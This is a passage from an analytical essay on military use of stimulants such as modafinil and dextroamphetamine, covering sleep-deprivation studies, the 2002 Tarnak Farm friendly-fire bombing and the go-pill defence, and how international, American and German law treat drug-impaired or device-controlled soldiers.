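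Van Cutsem and colleagues studied the group most like the people who will take the drug. They tested 11 Belgian student military pilots as part of preparations for regulating modafinil on deployments. Each pilot stayed awake for 24 hours twice, once on a placebo that the researchers had described as slow-release caffeine and once on modafinil, with 200 milligrams at eight in the evening and another 200 at four in the morning. The pilots did the tests at home because of pandemic rules. Modafinil improved their vigilance at two and four in the morning. Their ratings of their own performance were somewhat related to their reaction times on the placebo, but not on modafinil.

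This may mean that the pilots had lost track of how well they were doing, or the drug may have kept their reactions so steady that there was little change for them to notice. Also, a rating that no longer follows performance isn't necessarily too high. Van Cutsem and colleagues treat overconfidence as an open question and suggest using war games to find out whether it matters on operations.

There is also evidence that modafinil does not make people more confident in general. PsyPost's *Neuroscience study indicates the narcolepsy drug modafinil enhances cognitive control* (2020) reports an experiment in which the drug helped healthy volunteers deal with conflicting information but did not change how well they thought they had done. Jialin Li, the study's first author, took this as a sign that modafinil improves thinking and doesn't just make people feel good about it. Van Cutsem and colleagues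 mention earlier work in which people who had slept showed only a trend towards mild overconfidence. The strongest evidence of overconfidence comes from exhausted people on 300 milligrams, more than the 200 that the Dutch crews took, so both sleep loss and dose may matter.

In service, the pilot's own report is one of the main ways to learn how a drug affects her, so overconfidence would do most damage there. She may not feel what the drug is doing. The Dutch volunteers correctly identified what they had taken only slightly more than half the time, and between 16 and 20 per cent mistook modafinil or caffeine for the placebo. The trial dose that American aircrew take on the ground could be more useful if somebody compared how well the pilot thought she had done with how well she actually did. The best time would be four in the morning, since a good result after a normal night's sleep is weak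 evidence of how she would perform when exhausted.

Such a test might also identify operators who benefit too little from the drug to justify taking it. The Belgian pilots differed in how much modafinil helped them, and these differences were very stable from one test to the next. But each pilot took the drug in only one trial, so it is not yet known whether a pilot who benefits on one deployment will benefit on another.

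### Moral judgment without sleep

Some decisions about force have no answer that a researcher could mark right or wrong. An operator deciding whether to strike a mortar crew in the courtyard of an apartment block where families live must judge what matters more, and sleep loss seems to affect that kind of judgment too.

In a 2010 study, Olav Kjellevold Olsen, Ståle Pallesen and Jarle Eid asked 71 Norwegian naval and army officer cadets to judge moral dilemmas, once when rested and once straight after a combat exercise on very little sleep. When sleep-deprived, the cadets relied much less on general principles and much more on established rules. Those who had reasoned best from principle when rested lost most of that ability. Some of that loss may be a statistical effect, because people who score unusually well once tend to do less well the next time. The overall shift towards rules is still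 relevant to targeting. A tired officer who sticks to rules may cope quite well with a fighter who is plainly surrendering, but she has more trouble judging proportionality, because no rule settles it.

In 2007 Killgore and colleagues put moral dilemmas to 26 adults, first rested and then after 53 hours awake. Without sleep, they took longer over emotionally charged dilemmas, such as those that required harming somebody directly, but no longer over the others. Some also became more willing to accept solutions that went against their own moral beliefs, though people with high emotional intelligence changed less. In a targeting cell, a slower answer uses up time the operator might need to look again, even if the answer is no worse.

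Neither experiment tested dextroamphetamine or modafinil, so neither shows whether a go pill would restore the cadets' principles. Li's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, because modafinil helped the volunteers with cognitive conflict but had no measurable effect on emotional conflict. The dilemmas that slowed Killgore's sleepless participants were the emotional ones. This is weak evidence, since the tasks were very different and nobody has tested the two together.

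### Compared with whom?

Suppose troops are under fire at dawn with children nearby, no relief crew is available, and the operator of the aircraft overhead has been awake all night. The realistic alternative to giving her a drug is having her continue without one. The drug will probably make her more likely to see the children. Its effect on her choice is less certain, and if it is modafinil, she may be less aware of her own mistakes. On balance, the drug seems more likely to help than to harm, though its advantage would shrink if her problem were uncertainty about the target rather than sleepiness.

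Nothing in these trials suggests that an exhausted operator on a stimulant is as good as a rested replacement at the decisions that matter most for civilians. Ten American F-117 pilots who took modafinil after a night without sleep did better than pilots without it on six of eight manoeuvres, but the drug did not keep them at their rested standard. In the card game, only sleep restored good choices. *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy* cites a review which found that repeated doses of modafinil did not prevent decline over a long period without sleep.

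Some may also want to give the drug to people who are not tired, to make them sharper. Bowman and colleagues' experiment is most useful for judging whether this works. Forty healthy adults, none of them sleep-deprived, came in on four days at least a week apart. Each day they took 15 milligrams of dextroamphetamine, 200 milligrams of modafinil, 30 milligrams of methylphenidate (Ritalin) or a placebo. Ninety minutes later they worked on a puzzle, choosing from ten or twelve items of different weights and values to make a knapsack's contents as valuable as possible without exceeding a weight limit.

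The drugs did not significantly change how often people found the best solution, which was about half the time, but the value of what they packed fell slightly. On dextroamphetamine they spent longer on each puzzle and moved items in and out about seven more times. The increases on modafinil were small enough to be chance. With all three drugs, each move achieved less, and people's first attempts at a full knapsack became more random. The people who did best on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs. Chance alone would bring them closer to the average, but not below it.

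The loss of value was small, and the task was a knapsack puzzle rather than a targeting decision, but the pattern is still worrying because a commander could mistake it for diligence. An operator might switch between more camera angles and spend longer on the screen while searching less systematically.

In *Pharmacological performance enhancement and the military*, Goodley (2020), a serving British Army officer, counts drug use "within restorative limits" as one of three permissible kinds, and she gives the same warning about poor planning as the Air Force manual. That limit fits much of this evidence, though the experiments suggest that "restorative" needs care, because dextroamphetamine restored people's alertness and appetite for risk but not their choices in the card game. A commander who relied on Goodley's limit would have to ask which abilities the drug had restored, and whether the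 mission required the others.

A pilot who takes a go pill in the ninth hour of a combat flight may have been awake for only 13 or 14 hours, if she slept normally beforehand. Her tiredness would then be closer to that of the Dutch volunteers, or even Bowman's, than to that of pilots who have missed one or two nights of sleep. Her attention may well be flagging, as pilots' attention did in the Gripen, so a stimulant could still help her. But the large gains in the simulator studies came from people who were much more sleep-deprived. Her judgment is less impaired than theirs was, so a stimulant could also do more damage to it.

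No one in these trials had to tell a fighter from a civilian, or decide whether the harm to a family was excessive. Researchers could come much closer to testing such decisions, without endangering anyone, by showing drone crews recorded footage in which the truth about each figure is known. Crews would choose whether to fire, hold back or use fuel on a second look, and say each time how sure they were. Every operator would do this rested, exhausted on a placebo and exhausted on the drug. With a few hundred decisions from each operator, even a small study could show whether the drug made them miss more children or fewer, and whether they still asked for a second look when they needed one.

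## What did the Tarnak Farm case show about the "go pill" defence?

On the night of 17 April 2002, an American fighter pilot who had taken dextroamphetamine bombed Canadian soldiers training near Kandahar, killing four and wounding eight. His lawyers later argued that the drug had affected his judgment. Nobody in the laboratory trials had to decide whether to drop a bomb, and this case does little to fill that gap in the evidence about the drug, because so many other things went wrong that night.

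### The bombing

Tarnak Farm was a walled former farm cooperative about 15 kilometres from the Kandahar airfield, according to Radio Canada International's *On this day Canada history April 17 2002 Afghan tragedy* (2020). Al-Qaeda had trained there, and coalition troops had since turned part of it into a firing range. That night a section of Princess Patricia's Canadian Light Infantry was practising with weapons ranging from side arms to shoulder-fired anti-tank munitions. Canada's Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry (2002) found that the soldiers had followed the coordination rules. Their fire was visible from the air but could not have reached aircraft at the height the Americans were flying.

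Two F-16s of the Illinois Air National Guard were passing overhead on their way back to the Gulf after a long patrol. Major William Umbach led the pair, and Major Harry Schmidt, a former instructor at the Navy's Top Gun school, was his wingman. Neither knew about the exercise, and they reported seeing "fireworks" on the ground.

Kozaryn (2002), in *U.S. Pilots Blamed for Friendly Fire Incident*, reports the order of events, without clock times, as the deputy commander of U.S. Central Command gave it to the press. Umbach took the flashes for anti-aircraft fire. He asked the controllers aboard an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs others, for permission to locate its source, and they agreed. Meanwhile, Schmidt asked to fire his cannon at the spot, and the controllers told him to stand by. Later they asked him for more information and told him to hold fire. He gave them the information, declared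 that he was acting in self-defence, rolled in and released a 500-pound laser-guided bomb. A moment later, a warning came that there were friendly troops at Kandahar and that the F-16s should leave.

According to the official transcript, as Schmidt's lawyers quote it, Umbach also said, "Let's just make sure it's not friendlies, that's all." The Air Force later treated this as a direction that Schmidt had ignored. His lawyers called it a general remark to anybody on the radio who might know something.

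The accounts also conflict over the last moments. Schmidt's lawyers said he saw another rocket launch just before he declared self-defence. But Captain Joseph Jasper, who was preparing to direct part of the exercise, testified that the Canadians had not fired for several minutes when the bomb went off, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Pilots used pep pills before friendly fire bombing*. If he was right, the threat had apparently stopped before Schmidt attacked. However, his estimate was rough, and a bomb had just landed near him.

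In its *Detailed Findings* (2002), the Tarnak Farm Board of Inquiry traced the attack to a failure of perception. Schmidt mistook a training exercise for enemy fire, and the Board thought expectation had played a significant part. He then failed to mark the spot properly, so he could not give the controllers coordinates that might have led someone to connect the flashes with the range. The AWACS crew did not know about the range either. The pilots' own squadron had filtered out airspace information that might have prevented the attack. A separate coalition investigation, led jointly by an American and a Canadian general, blamed the pilots' lack of flight discipline and treated failings in their immediate command as contributing factors.

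### The doses

Both pilots had prescriptions for go pills and sedatives. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Air Force May Have a Bitter Pill to Swallow in ‘Friendly Fire’*, each had taken 5 to 10 milligrams of a stimulant during the flight. The timing is less certain, but AVweb's *…As “Go Pills” Fuel Military Pilots* cites an ABC television report that Schmidt took his pill about an hour before he saw the firing. If so, the drug level in his blood was probably still rising when he saw it.

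Umbach's lawyer, David Beck, also claimed that the pilots received antidepressants after missions. He may have meant the sedatives, since Central Command's report, as the Los Angeles Times quotes it, mentions only "go and no-go pills".

These were ordinary doses for aircrew. Mark Rosekind, a former head of fatigue studies at a NASA research centre, compared them to low doses of caffeine, but said the effect would depend on how many pills the men had taken in the preceding weeks. Both had been deployed for more than a month and had complained about the round-the-clock operations. One cannot infer much about Schmidt's state from the size of a single tablet without knowing what else he had taken and how he had slept.

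### Did the pilots have a choice?

The Air Force charged both men and, in January 2003, held a hearing at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana to decide whether they should face a court-martial. An Article 32 hearing, as this is called in American military law, works somewhat like a civilian grand jury. Beck argued there that the pills might have impaired the pilots' judgment and that the manufacturer's warnings supported him. The manufacturer did warn that dextroamphetamine could impair a patient's ability to do hazardous things such as operate machinery or drive.

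The defence also argued that the pilots should not be held fully responsible because they felt "compelled" or "pressured" by Air Force leaders to take the pills, according to Go Flight Medicine's *Tarnak Farm*. Schmidt's lawyers later went further in a memo to the Air Force, which a blog posted as Jagmire's *Appeal of Nonjudicial Punishment* (2004). They claimed that Air Combat Command, which runs the fighter force, had directed crews to take amphetamines. They also called the consent form defective because it did not warn pilots against taking the drug before hazardous activity, which presumably includes combat.

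The Air Force replied that use was voluntary and that it had tested the pills thoroughly. A spokeswoman said it had never attributed an accident to stimulants but had cited fatigue as a contributing cause in nearly 100 accidents. In the week the hearing was due to open, the Air Force's news service explained the policy in *Program keeps pilots awake, alert* (Elliott, 2003). Colonel Tom Hyde told Elliott that pilots chose whether to carry the pills on a flight and then whether to swallow them. He thought it advisable to carry them but said the decision was "up to you".

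Both sides could be telling the truth about this. A pilot may face no punishment for refusing and still have to choose between taking the pill and staying behind. His commander would have good reason not to send a drowsy man alone on a nine-hour night patrol, whatever the man had or hadn't signed. Refusing is also harder when everybody else has agreed. An anonymous Air Force survey of fighter pilots after the 1991 Gulf War, reproduced in GulfLINK (1996), found that 57 per cent had used go pills in combat, ranging from 3 per cent in some units to 96 per cent in others. (Some writers give 65 per cent for the war, but that figure is for the deployment that preceded it.) The survey linked most of the variation to fatigue and the demands of the mission, and fewer than half of the pilots replied. It therefore doesn't prove that pilots were pressured, but a pilot who wanted to decline in a unit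 where 96 per cent had used the pills would have been nearly alone.

The consent form has another limitation, which neither side seems to have raised. Medical consent protects a patient who accepts a risk to himself. But if a stimulant makes a pilot quicker to bomb, much of the risk falls on people on the ground, and the Canadians at Tarnak Farm had not consented to it.

### The main defence

Schmidt's civilian lawyer, Charles Gittins, did not centre his case on the drug. Asked before the hearing whether dextroamphetamine had affected the pilots' perceptions, he said, "I don't know." He blamed a series of breakdowns, above all the failure to tell the pilots about the exercise.

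Much of this was true. The Canadian Board agreed that the pilots lacked the information and that having it could have changed what they did. According to the defence memo, an officer whom the Air Force had appointed to advise the defence concluded that, without the information, Schmidt's decision was reasonable. But part of the failure lay with the pilots' own squadron, which Umbach commanded on that deployment and whose planning had filtered out the airspace material.

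The two arguments also partly conflict. If a clear-headed pilot with the same poor information would have dropped the bomb, the drug made no difference. If that pilot would have held back, the missing information does not excuse what Schmidt did. Lawyers can reasonably offer a court both arguments and let it choose. They can also combine them by arguing that bad information led Schmidt to think somebody was shooting at Umbach, and that the drug made him act too soon.

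The defence's expert, Dr Lipman, came close to saying this. According to the memo, he thought the amphetamines made Schmidt misjudge how long the firing lasted and act faster than he otherwise would have. This is the most specific claim anyone made about the drug, and it would fit Jasper's testimony that the firing had already stopped. But that testimony would also fit an ordinary mistake by a tired man who had been looking through night-vision goggles for five hours.

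### How the case ended

Each pilot initially faced four counts of involuntary manslaughter, eight of aggravated assault and one of dereliction of duty, with a maximum sentence of 64 years in prison. The federal judge Jeanne Scott, who later reviewed the history of the case in *Schmidt v. United States Air Force* (2007), wrote that the officer who conducted the hearing recommended in March 2003 that the Air Force dismiss the criminal charges.

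The decision was up to Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson, the commander of the Eighth Air Force. In June he reprimanded Umbach for leadership failures and said he would support Umbach's request to retire, according to the Eighth Air Force's *General Carlson's Decisions in Tarnak Farms Cases* (2003). He offered Schmidt nonjudicial punishment under Article 15 of the military code, in which a commander hears the case himself and can impose only minor penalties. Schmidt refused and demanded a court-martial. Carlson then sent only the dereliction charge to trial, not the manslaughter or assault charges, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot referred to court-martial*.

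That trial never took place. After another year of preliminary proceedings, Schmidt asked to accept nonjudicial punishment. The Washington Times (2004) reported that he changed his mind once the Air Force agreed to let him stay on active duty, though he had to accept a non-flying job. Carlson held a closed one-hour hearing on 1 July 2004 and found him guilty of dereliction. The penalty was a reprimand and the loss of $5,672 in pay, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident* (2004). In August General Hal Hornburg, the head of Air Combat Command, denied his appeal. Schmidt later sued the Air Force for publishing the reprimand, and Scott ruled against him in 2007, but that case was about privacy.

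Some accounts are understandably confused about how the case ended. A general sent Schmidt for court-martial, and newspapers reported that he was "guilty", but a commander made that finding, and it was not a criminal conviction. Go Flight Medicine calls the final proceeding an Article 32 hearing, which had taken place earlier, in January 2003. Radio Canada International reports that Schmidt lost two months' pay and agreed to retire, but Umbach was the one who retired, and the maximum fine was half a month's pay for each of two months, or one month's pay in total.

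### Did anyone rule on the drug?

No court ruled on whether stimulants were a factor. A Pentagon investigation came closest, and according to the Los Angeles Times it ruled them out and blamed "reckless" behaviour. The newspaper does not give the reasons for that conclusion. They matter more because the military had itself issued the pills, though its conclusion may still be right. The Canadian Board, which had no such interest, does not mention stimulants in its published summary, but censors removed some passages.

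Carlson doesn't mention the drug either in the conclusions the Air Force published. He wrote that Schmidt had disregarded an order and shown "arrogance and a lack of flight discipline". Carlson reasoned that if Schmidt had really felt threatened, he would have taken evasive action and waited at a safe distance for instructions. He concluded that Schmidt had used self-defence as a pretext to hit what he had rashly decided was an enemy position.

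The drug would matter differently under this explanation than under the Canadian Board's. If Schmidt sincerely misread the flashes, as the Board thought, the question is whether dextroamphetamine distorted his perception; if he wanted to attack and looked for a justification, it is whether the drug weakened his restraint. Schmidt's lawyers rejected the charge of pretext, pointing out that Brigadier General Sargeant, the American who led the investigation, had declined to make it at the hearing. By their account, he testified that Schmidt acted reasonably at the moment of release but should not have been there at all. If so, one would have to look for the drug's effect in Schmidt's earlier decision to move closer to the flashes, when he could still have flown away.

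In the appeal, the lawyers did raise the drug's role with a senior officer, relying on Dr Lipman's evidence. But they objected to that officer, Hornburg, because they held him ultimately responsible for the orders to use stimulants, so he was being asked to find fault with his own policy. Schmidt had given up his court-martial, which would have been the best chance to test the defence. An independent judge could have heard Lipman there, and prosecutors could have cross-examined him and called their own experts.

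### What one bombing can prove

The closest comparison is with Umbach, who had taken the same drug and was flying in the same area, and who wondered aloud whether the people below were friendly. Evidently a go pill does not make every pilot attack. But because both men had taken it, the comparison cannot show what Schmidt would have done without it. They may also have differed in dose, timing and temperament.

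Even good statistics could not show whether the stimulant caused Schmidt to drop the bomb. Suppose that one in every 100 exhausted pilots who saw those flashes would drop a bomb without a stimulant, and two would with it. Doubling the risk would be a strong reason to change the policy. But half of the bombings by pilots on the drug would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell whether Schmidt's was one of them. To estimate such a risk, investigators would need data from many encounters with unidentified ground fire, including those in which the pilot dropped no bomb. They would also have to adjust for fatigue, because the pilots who take stimulants tend to be the most tired.

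It is also unclear what Schmidt's conduct on the pill should be compared with. Without it, he might have been too drowsy to notice the flashes or too tired to care about them. He might also have made the same mistake, but more slowly. Or he might not have been there, because the Air Force could not have flown such long patrols with a single pilot in each aircraft. The defence memo alleges that the missions exceeded the Air Force's own limits on the working day in single-pilot aircraft, that a colonel told Hornburg so, and that the stimulants were meant to compensate.

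That allegation comes from defence lawyers, but it deserves more attention than it received because it does not depend on how the drug affected Schmidt's brain. If planners used pills to keep pilots flying beyond a safe working day, they share responsibility for sending a tired pilot over Kandahar, even if the drug only kept him awake. Investigators could use duty rosters and orders to confirm or refute the allegation without an expert on amphetamines.

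Schmidt had the opportunity to refuse, which matters for the wider debate about control. No device fired for him, and the controllers had told him both to stand by and to hold fire. Any loss of control would therefore have been in his ability to read the situation and restrain himself. Tiredness, fear and bad information also affect those abilities, and the inquiries had ample evidence of bad information.

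### The policy since 2002

The Air Force had already banned stimulants once, after some commanders in the 1991 war worried that their pilots were becoming addicted. The Los Angeles Times dates the ban to 1991 and its reversal to 1996, but ABC News' *U.S. Combat Pilots on Speed* dates the ban to 1992 and attributes it to General Merrill McPeak, then the Air Force's chief of staff. McPeak thought that anyone who needed a pill to face something tough was "in the wrong business".

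Tarnak Farm did not lead to another lasting ban. In Elliott's January 2003 account, the go pill was 5 or 10 milligrams of Dexedrine, used as a last resort after diet, exercise and sleep. Only fighter and bomber crews could use it, because commanders could put extra pilots on tankers and transport aircraft. The Air Force's current manual keeps the ground trial, the signed consent form and the right to decline. Under the rules the Congressional Research Service describes, flight surgeons issue limited quantities, monitor aviators and collect unused pills.

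Dextroamphetamine, the drug Schmidt took, is still on the authorised list. The Air Force has added modafinil, though it is unclear whether the bombing had anything to do with that. The manual also covers crews of remotely piloted aircraft. They may have to protect troops on the ground, but nobody is shooting at them, so they can wait more often than a pilot in Schmidt's position.

The ground trial would probably not have caught the problem that Schmidt's lawyers described. Elliott says its purpose is to find out how the medication affects each pilot's body. A pilot could pass with a steady pulse and no headache without anyone learning whether the drug made him quicker to decide that lights in the dark were an attack.

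## Does a drug or device issued by the military excuse the soldier?

Schmidt was never court-martialed, so no judge had to decide whether an issued stimulant can excuse a pilot who kills the wrong people. A judge could have used the test in Article 31 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). That article, *Grounds for excluding criminal responsibility*, protects a defendant from conviction if a mental disease or defect, or a state of intoxication, had destroyed certain capacities when she acted. A go pill at the usual dose would almost never destroy those capacities.

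### What the soldier must have lost

It is enough that the soldier was unable either to appreciate the nature or unlawfulness of her conduct or to control it so as to obey the law. A pilot who hallucinates that she is dropping dummy bombs on a training range does not appreciate the nature of what she is doing. If she instead knows that the village below is full of civilians and that bombing it is a crime, but a drug has left her unable to stop herself, she has lost the ability to control her conduct.

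The test is demanding because it requires that the drug "destroys" these capacities. *Soldier 2.0* (Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner, 2016) points out that a drug that merely diminishes them does not lead to an acquittal. An operator on a stimulant may be more willing to take risks or may overrate her own performance, as some volunteers did in the sleep-loss trials. She still knows that she is launching a missile and that killing civilians is a crime, and she can take her hand off the switch. If the drug has kept her awake, she probably understands the situation better than she would have without it. Heavy amphetamine use, however, can cause psychosis, and a soldier who fired during a paranoid delusion might well meet the test.

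An operator who makes an honest mistake may not need the test. Suppose the drone operator mistakes a length of pipe for a rocket launcher and kills the man carrying it. Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge for most crimes, and she did not mean to attack a civilian. She would have an answer to that charge whether or not she had taken a tablet, though the tablet might help explain the mistake. She would need the intoxication clause if she had known he was a civilian and fired anyway, but a small dose of stimulant is least convincing as an explanation for that.

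The Statute treats disease and intoxication separately. According to Ambos, in *Other Grounds for Excluding Criminal Responsibility*, a mental disease or defect must be more than a momentary disturbance, so the effects of a drug that wears off overnight count as intoxication. Intoxication covers alcohol and drugs, but only substances that enter the body from outside.

This limit is a problem for devices, because an electric current is not a substance. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner would extend the clause by analogy to a brain interface that has the same effect as a drug, but not to an enhancement that makes the body release more of its own adrenaline. If a tablet made one soldier lose control and an implant that raised his hormone levels did the same to another, only the first could plead intoxication. The court might still excuse the second, because Article 31 allows it to consider grounds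 that the Statute doesn't list, provided they come from the law the court applies.

### Is a pill under pressure voluntary?

The intoxication clause does not protect a soldier who became intoxicated voluntarily and knew, or disregarded the risk, that she was likely to commit a crime within the court's jurisdiction as a result. Chatham House summarises the rule as excusing only involuntary intoxication, which is stricter than the text. A soldier who chose to drink can still use the defence unless she also knew or disregarded that risk.

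The governments that negotiated the clause disagreed sharply. Ambos reports that most Arab states saw excessive drinking as a reason for harsher punishment, while Western states generally saw intoxication as a reason for leniency or even acquittal. They compromised in a footnote to a negotiating document, which said voluntary intoxication would generally not excuse genocide or crimes against humanity but might excuse isolated war crimes. The Statute contains no such limit. *Under pressure* (Moran, 2015) criticises the Statute for allowing defences even to the gravest crimes, which national systems tend not to do.

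Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner doubt that taking a drug can ever be truly voluntary in a military hierarchy when the mission, and sometimes people's lives, may depend on it. They note that the Air Force consent form for Dexedrine warned pilots that they might be grounded for "safety reasons" if they refused to carry the pills. But some cases are less voluntary than others. Ambos mentions American soldiers in Vietnam who apparently received LSD without knowing it, and if so, they did not take it voluntarily. A soldier who swallows a named drug on a direct order knows what she is taking but faces punishment if she refuses. A pilot who fears losing her place on a mission has more of a choice, though neither option is attractive.

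Even if a pilot took a go pill freely, she would lose the defence only if she had known or disregarded the risk that it would lead her to commit a crime. If her flight surgeon had told her the tablet would make her safer, she would have done neither. Her position would be worse if the drug had made her paranoid in the ground trial and she had hidden it, or if she had secretly doubled the dose. The main obstacle to her defence is therefore the high threshold set by the word "destroys", and arguing that career pressure made her take the pill would not lower it.

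Pressure and impairment could still affect her sentence. The ICC's rules list "substantially diminished mental capacity" as a mitigating circumstance. In the Čelebići case, which concerned crimes at a prison camp in Bosnia, the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal likewise held that an impaired mind could reduce a sentence but not lead to an acquittal.

### American and German law

An American soldier is far more likely to face a court-martial than the ICC, because the United States has not joined the court. The American military defence of lack of mental responsibility is narrower than the defence in Article 31. The accused must prove by clear and convincing evidence that a severe mental disease or defect left him unable to appreciate the nature and quality, or the wrongfulness, of his acts. Military courts apply much the same test of understanding to involuntary intoxication. A soldier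 who knew that he was committing murder but could not stop himself would have an argument at the ICC that this test does not allow.

American military law also recognises partial mental responsibility, which allows the accused to offer evidence that his mental condition kept him from forming an intent that the prosecution has to prove. It is not a separate defence. If a soldier killed someone in a sudden panic caused by a drug, for example, he may not have planned the killing, and the military jury could then convict him of a lesser form of murder.

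Private George MacDonald's case is more relevant to issued drugs than Schmidt's. In 2008 he stabbed a sleeping recruit to death at Fort Benning, Georgia, while taking varenicline, which the Army had prescribed to help him stop smoking. A court-martial convicted him of premeditated murder. In 2014 the highest American military court overturned the conviction because the trial judge had not told the jury that it could consider involuntary intoxication. The ruling established that a soldier who willingly takes a prescribed drug may still be involuntarily intoxicated if the drug affects him in a way he had no reason to expect, but it did not establish that varenicline excused MacDonald.

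German law takes a middle position. A defendant who could not understand that his act was wrong, or could not act on that understanding, is not guilty, and a court may reduce the sentence if either ability was substantially impaired. If he was too intoxicated to be guilty of the act itself, prosecutors can still charge him with a separate offence that punishes him for becoming intoxicated. Ambos explains that it applies to anyone who becomes intoxicated intentionally or negligently and then commits a wrongful act in that state. It would rarely apply to a pilot who took the prescribed dose, because following medical advice is not negligent. Ambos also thinks offences of this kind fit badly with the ICC's requirement of intent and knowledge.

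### The mefloquine cases

Lawyers and campaigners have also blamed mefloquine, a malaria prevention drug issued by the military, for two of the worst crimes by Western soldiers in recent decades. Mefloquine does not enhance performance, but the soldiers who took it were following military medical policy. Since 2013 the American drug regulator has required its strongest warning about the drug's psychiatric and neurological side effects. Some of these can continue after someone stops taking the drug, so a lawyer might plead mental disease as well as intoxication.

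In March 1993 Canadian soldiers in Somalia tortured and killed Shidane Arone, a sixteen-year-old they had caught at their base. Investigators identified Master Corporal Clayton Matchee, who had been taking mefloquine, as the main attacker. He suffered severe brain damage when he tried to hang himself in custody. A court-martial found him unfit to stand trial in 1994, and the authorities dropped the charges in 2008. The public inquiry into the Somalia mission, which the government cut short in 1997, reached no final conclusion about mefloquine.

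In March 2012 Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan at night and killed sixteen civilians in nearby villages. He pleaded guilty the following year to avoid the death penalty, and a military jury sentenced him to life without parole. It is unclear from the public record whether he was taking the antimalarial drug mefloquine at the time. His lawyers later raised the possibility in an unsuccessful appeal. He had also been drinking and taking steroids, neither of which the Army had given him. Bales returned to base between the attacks and told another soldier what he had done, which would have made it hard to argue that he did not understand his actions.

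Neither case tested the defence, because Matchee never stood trial and Bales admitted his guilt. They are also poor guides to cases involving go pills. Mefloquine can cause hallucinations and paranoia in people who take it as directed, so a claim of destroyed capacity is at least plausible for some users. Nobody has shown that a tablet of dextroamphetamine has such effects on a healthy pilot.

### Responsibility for choosing the drug

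A soldier can be legally guilty even if a drug has changed how he relates to what he did. In 2008 the philosopher Jessica Wolfendale argued that armed forces should reject enhancements that undermine soldiers' moral responsibility, even if they are medically safe. She reasoned that armed forces claim to fight by ethical standards, which only people who can answer for their actions can meet. She also thought soldiers' moral growth and well-being depend on being able to feel guilt and remorse.

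Her argument applies more strongly to some drugs than to others. Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner mention research into drugs that reduce fear or weaken traumatic memories. A soldier who took one before a raid and shot a prisoner might know exactly what he was doing, and so be fully guilty, but feel afterwards that the killing had little to do with him. A go pill threatens this kind of responsibility much less, since it is meant to keep a pilot awake, not to dull her feelings about what she does.

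One reply is that a soldier who chose to take the drug is responsible for what he did under its influence. Criminal law has a version of this idea called *actio libera in causa*, roughly "an act free in its origin". It prevents someone who got drunk in order to commit a crime from using drunkenness as a defense. Legal systems generally accept the principle for someone who planned the crime, but they disagree about whether it applies to someone who carelessly failed to foresee that he might commit one.

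The reply works well against a soldier who gets drunk before guarding prisoners, because he can foresee the danger. It is much weaker against a pilot prescribed a drug to keep her awake. She chose to stay awake, but if the drug also made her quicker to attack, her doctor and commander were better placed to know about that risk. The reply also does not address remorse, since a soldier can accept that he chose to take a drug and still feel detached from the killing.

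In a July 2026 JURIST article, *War Crimes Committed on Stimulants Deserve Harsher Punishment Under International Law*, the American physician Joel Zivot proposed that the ICC treat drugged combat as an aggravating circumstance in any war crime. He also suggested a new protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which would take longer. Zivot cites the German army's order of 35 million methamphetamine tablets before it invaded France in 1940, and Israeli media reports that Hamas fighters carried Captagon, an amphetamine-type stimulant, in the attack of 7 October 2023. He argues that such drugs make soldiers feel invincible and more aggressive.

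Zivot's proposal partly resembles the position of the Arab states at the Rome negotiations, and it makes sense when a fighter takes a large dose to make an atrocity easier to commit. As a general rule, it would be unfair because it would punish a soldier more severely for taking what his army gave him, and it makes no exception for the small doses that pilots take against fatigue. It would also be hard to reconcile with the court's rule that diminished capacity can reduce a sentence. If Zivot is right about what the drugs do, his argument is stronger against the commander who hands them out, because the commander can plan the attack while sober.

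### When a device acts first

With some devices, the soldier may not have acted at all. Criminal liability normally requires a voluntary act or a culpable failure to act. If an enemy hacks a soldier's powered exoskeleton and makes it fire, Harrison Dinniss and Kleffner would give the soldier a defence similar to automatism, which covers movements that a person does not control. They mention a University of Washington experiment in which a researcher used signals from his brain to move the hand of a colleague on the other side of the campus. Nobody has shown that such a system could overpower a person who resisted, but if it could, the person whose finger pulled the trigger would not have intended to shoot.

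A brain interface that fires a weapon is a harder case, because the signal comes from the soldier's own brain. White (2008), in *Brave New World*, notes that the brain can recognise an object within about 200 milliseconds but may need longer to tell a fighter from a civilian. If a weapon were designed to fire as soon as the brain recognised an object, a pilot could kill a civilian before making any conscious choice. White thinks a court might then be unable to find either a voluntary act or a guilty state of mind.

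He also argues that the weapon would deny the pilot the chance to veto the shot. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet found that brain activity begins before people report deciding to move, but thought they still have about a tenth of a second to stop themselves. A weapon that fired on the earlier activity would remove that interval. Libet's findings remain controversial, but the legal point does not depend on them, because Koecke's Mode B soldier has no veto whether or not people have free will.

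White considers two reasons why the law requires an act. The first is that courts have had no reliable way to know what a defendant was thinking. A brain interface might weaken this reason by recording the signals that fired the weapon. The second is that punishing people for thoughts alone is unfair, and a recording doesn't change that. It might show that the soldier's brain responded to a figure in a doorway, but not that he had decided to kill that person.

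A prosecutor could answer White by pointing to the soldier's earlier voluntary acts of putting on the headset and switching on the weapon. Courts have convicted drivers who knew they were prone to seizures, drove anyway and killed somebody after losing consciousness. But those drivers knew the danger, whereas White thinks it unlikely that the operator of a brain-controlled weapon would know how often it hits the wrong target. If the army had told the soldier that the system was accurate, a court could hardly call him reckless for believing it.

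### Commanders who monitor or alter the brain

A device that reveals a soldier's state to other people may make them responsible too. Lubell and Al-Khateeb describe systems that would continuously send commanders data from soldiers' brains and bodies, including signs of stress and fatigue. Under the law of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty if he should have known that his troops were about to commit certain war crimes and did nothing to stop them, and access to this data increases what he should know.

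It is uncertain how much a commander could learn from a soldier's monitor data. High adrenaline is normal in a firefight and does not show that a soldier is about to murder a prisoner. A commander would have less excuse for ignoring a warning sign that the same soldier had shown before two earlier assaults. Commanders may also decline to collect the data, or switch the monitor off, so that nobody can later accuse them of having seen it.

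Lubell and Al-Khateeb also consider a commander who can intervene through the device, for example by stimulating a soldier's brain or releasing hormones. They suggest this may be equivalent to giving a direct order. The soldier might be less guilty, since the commander had interfered with the soldier's control over his actions.

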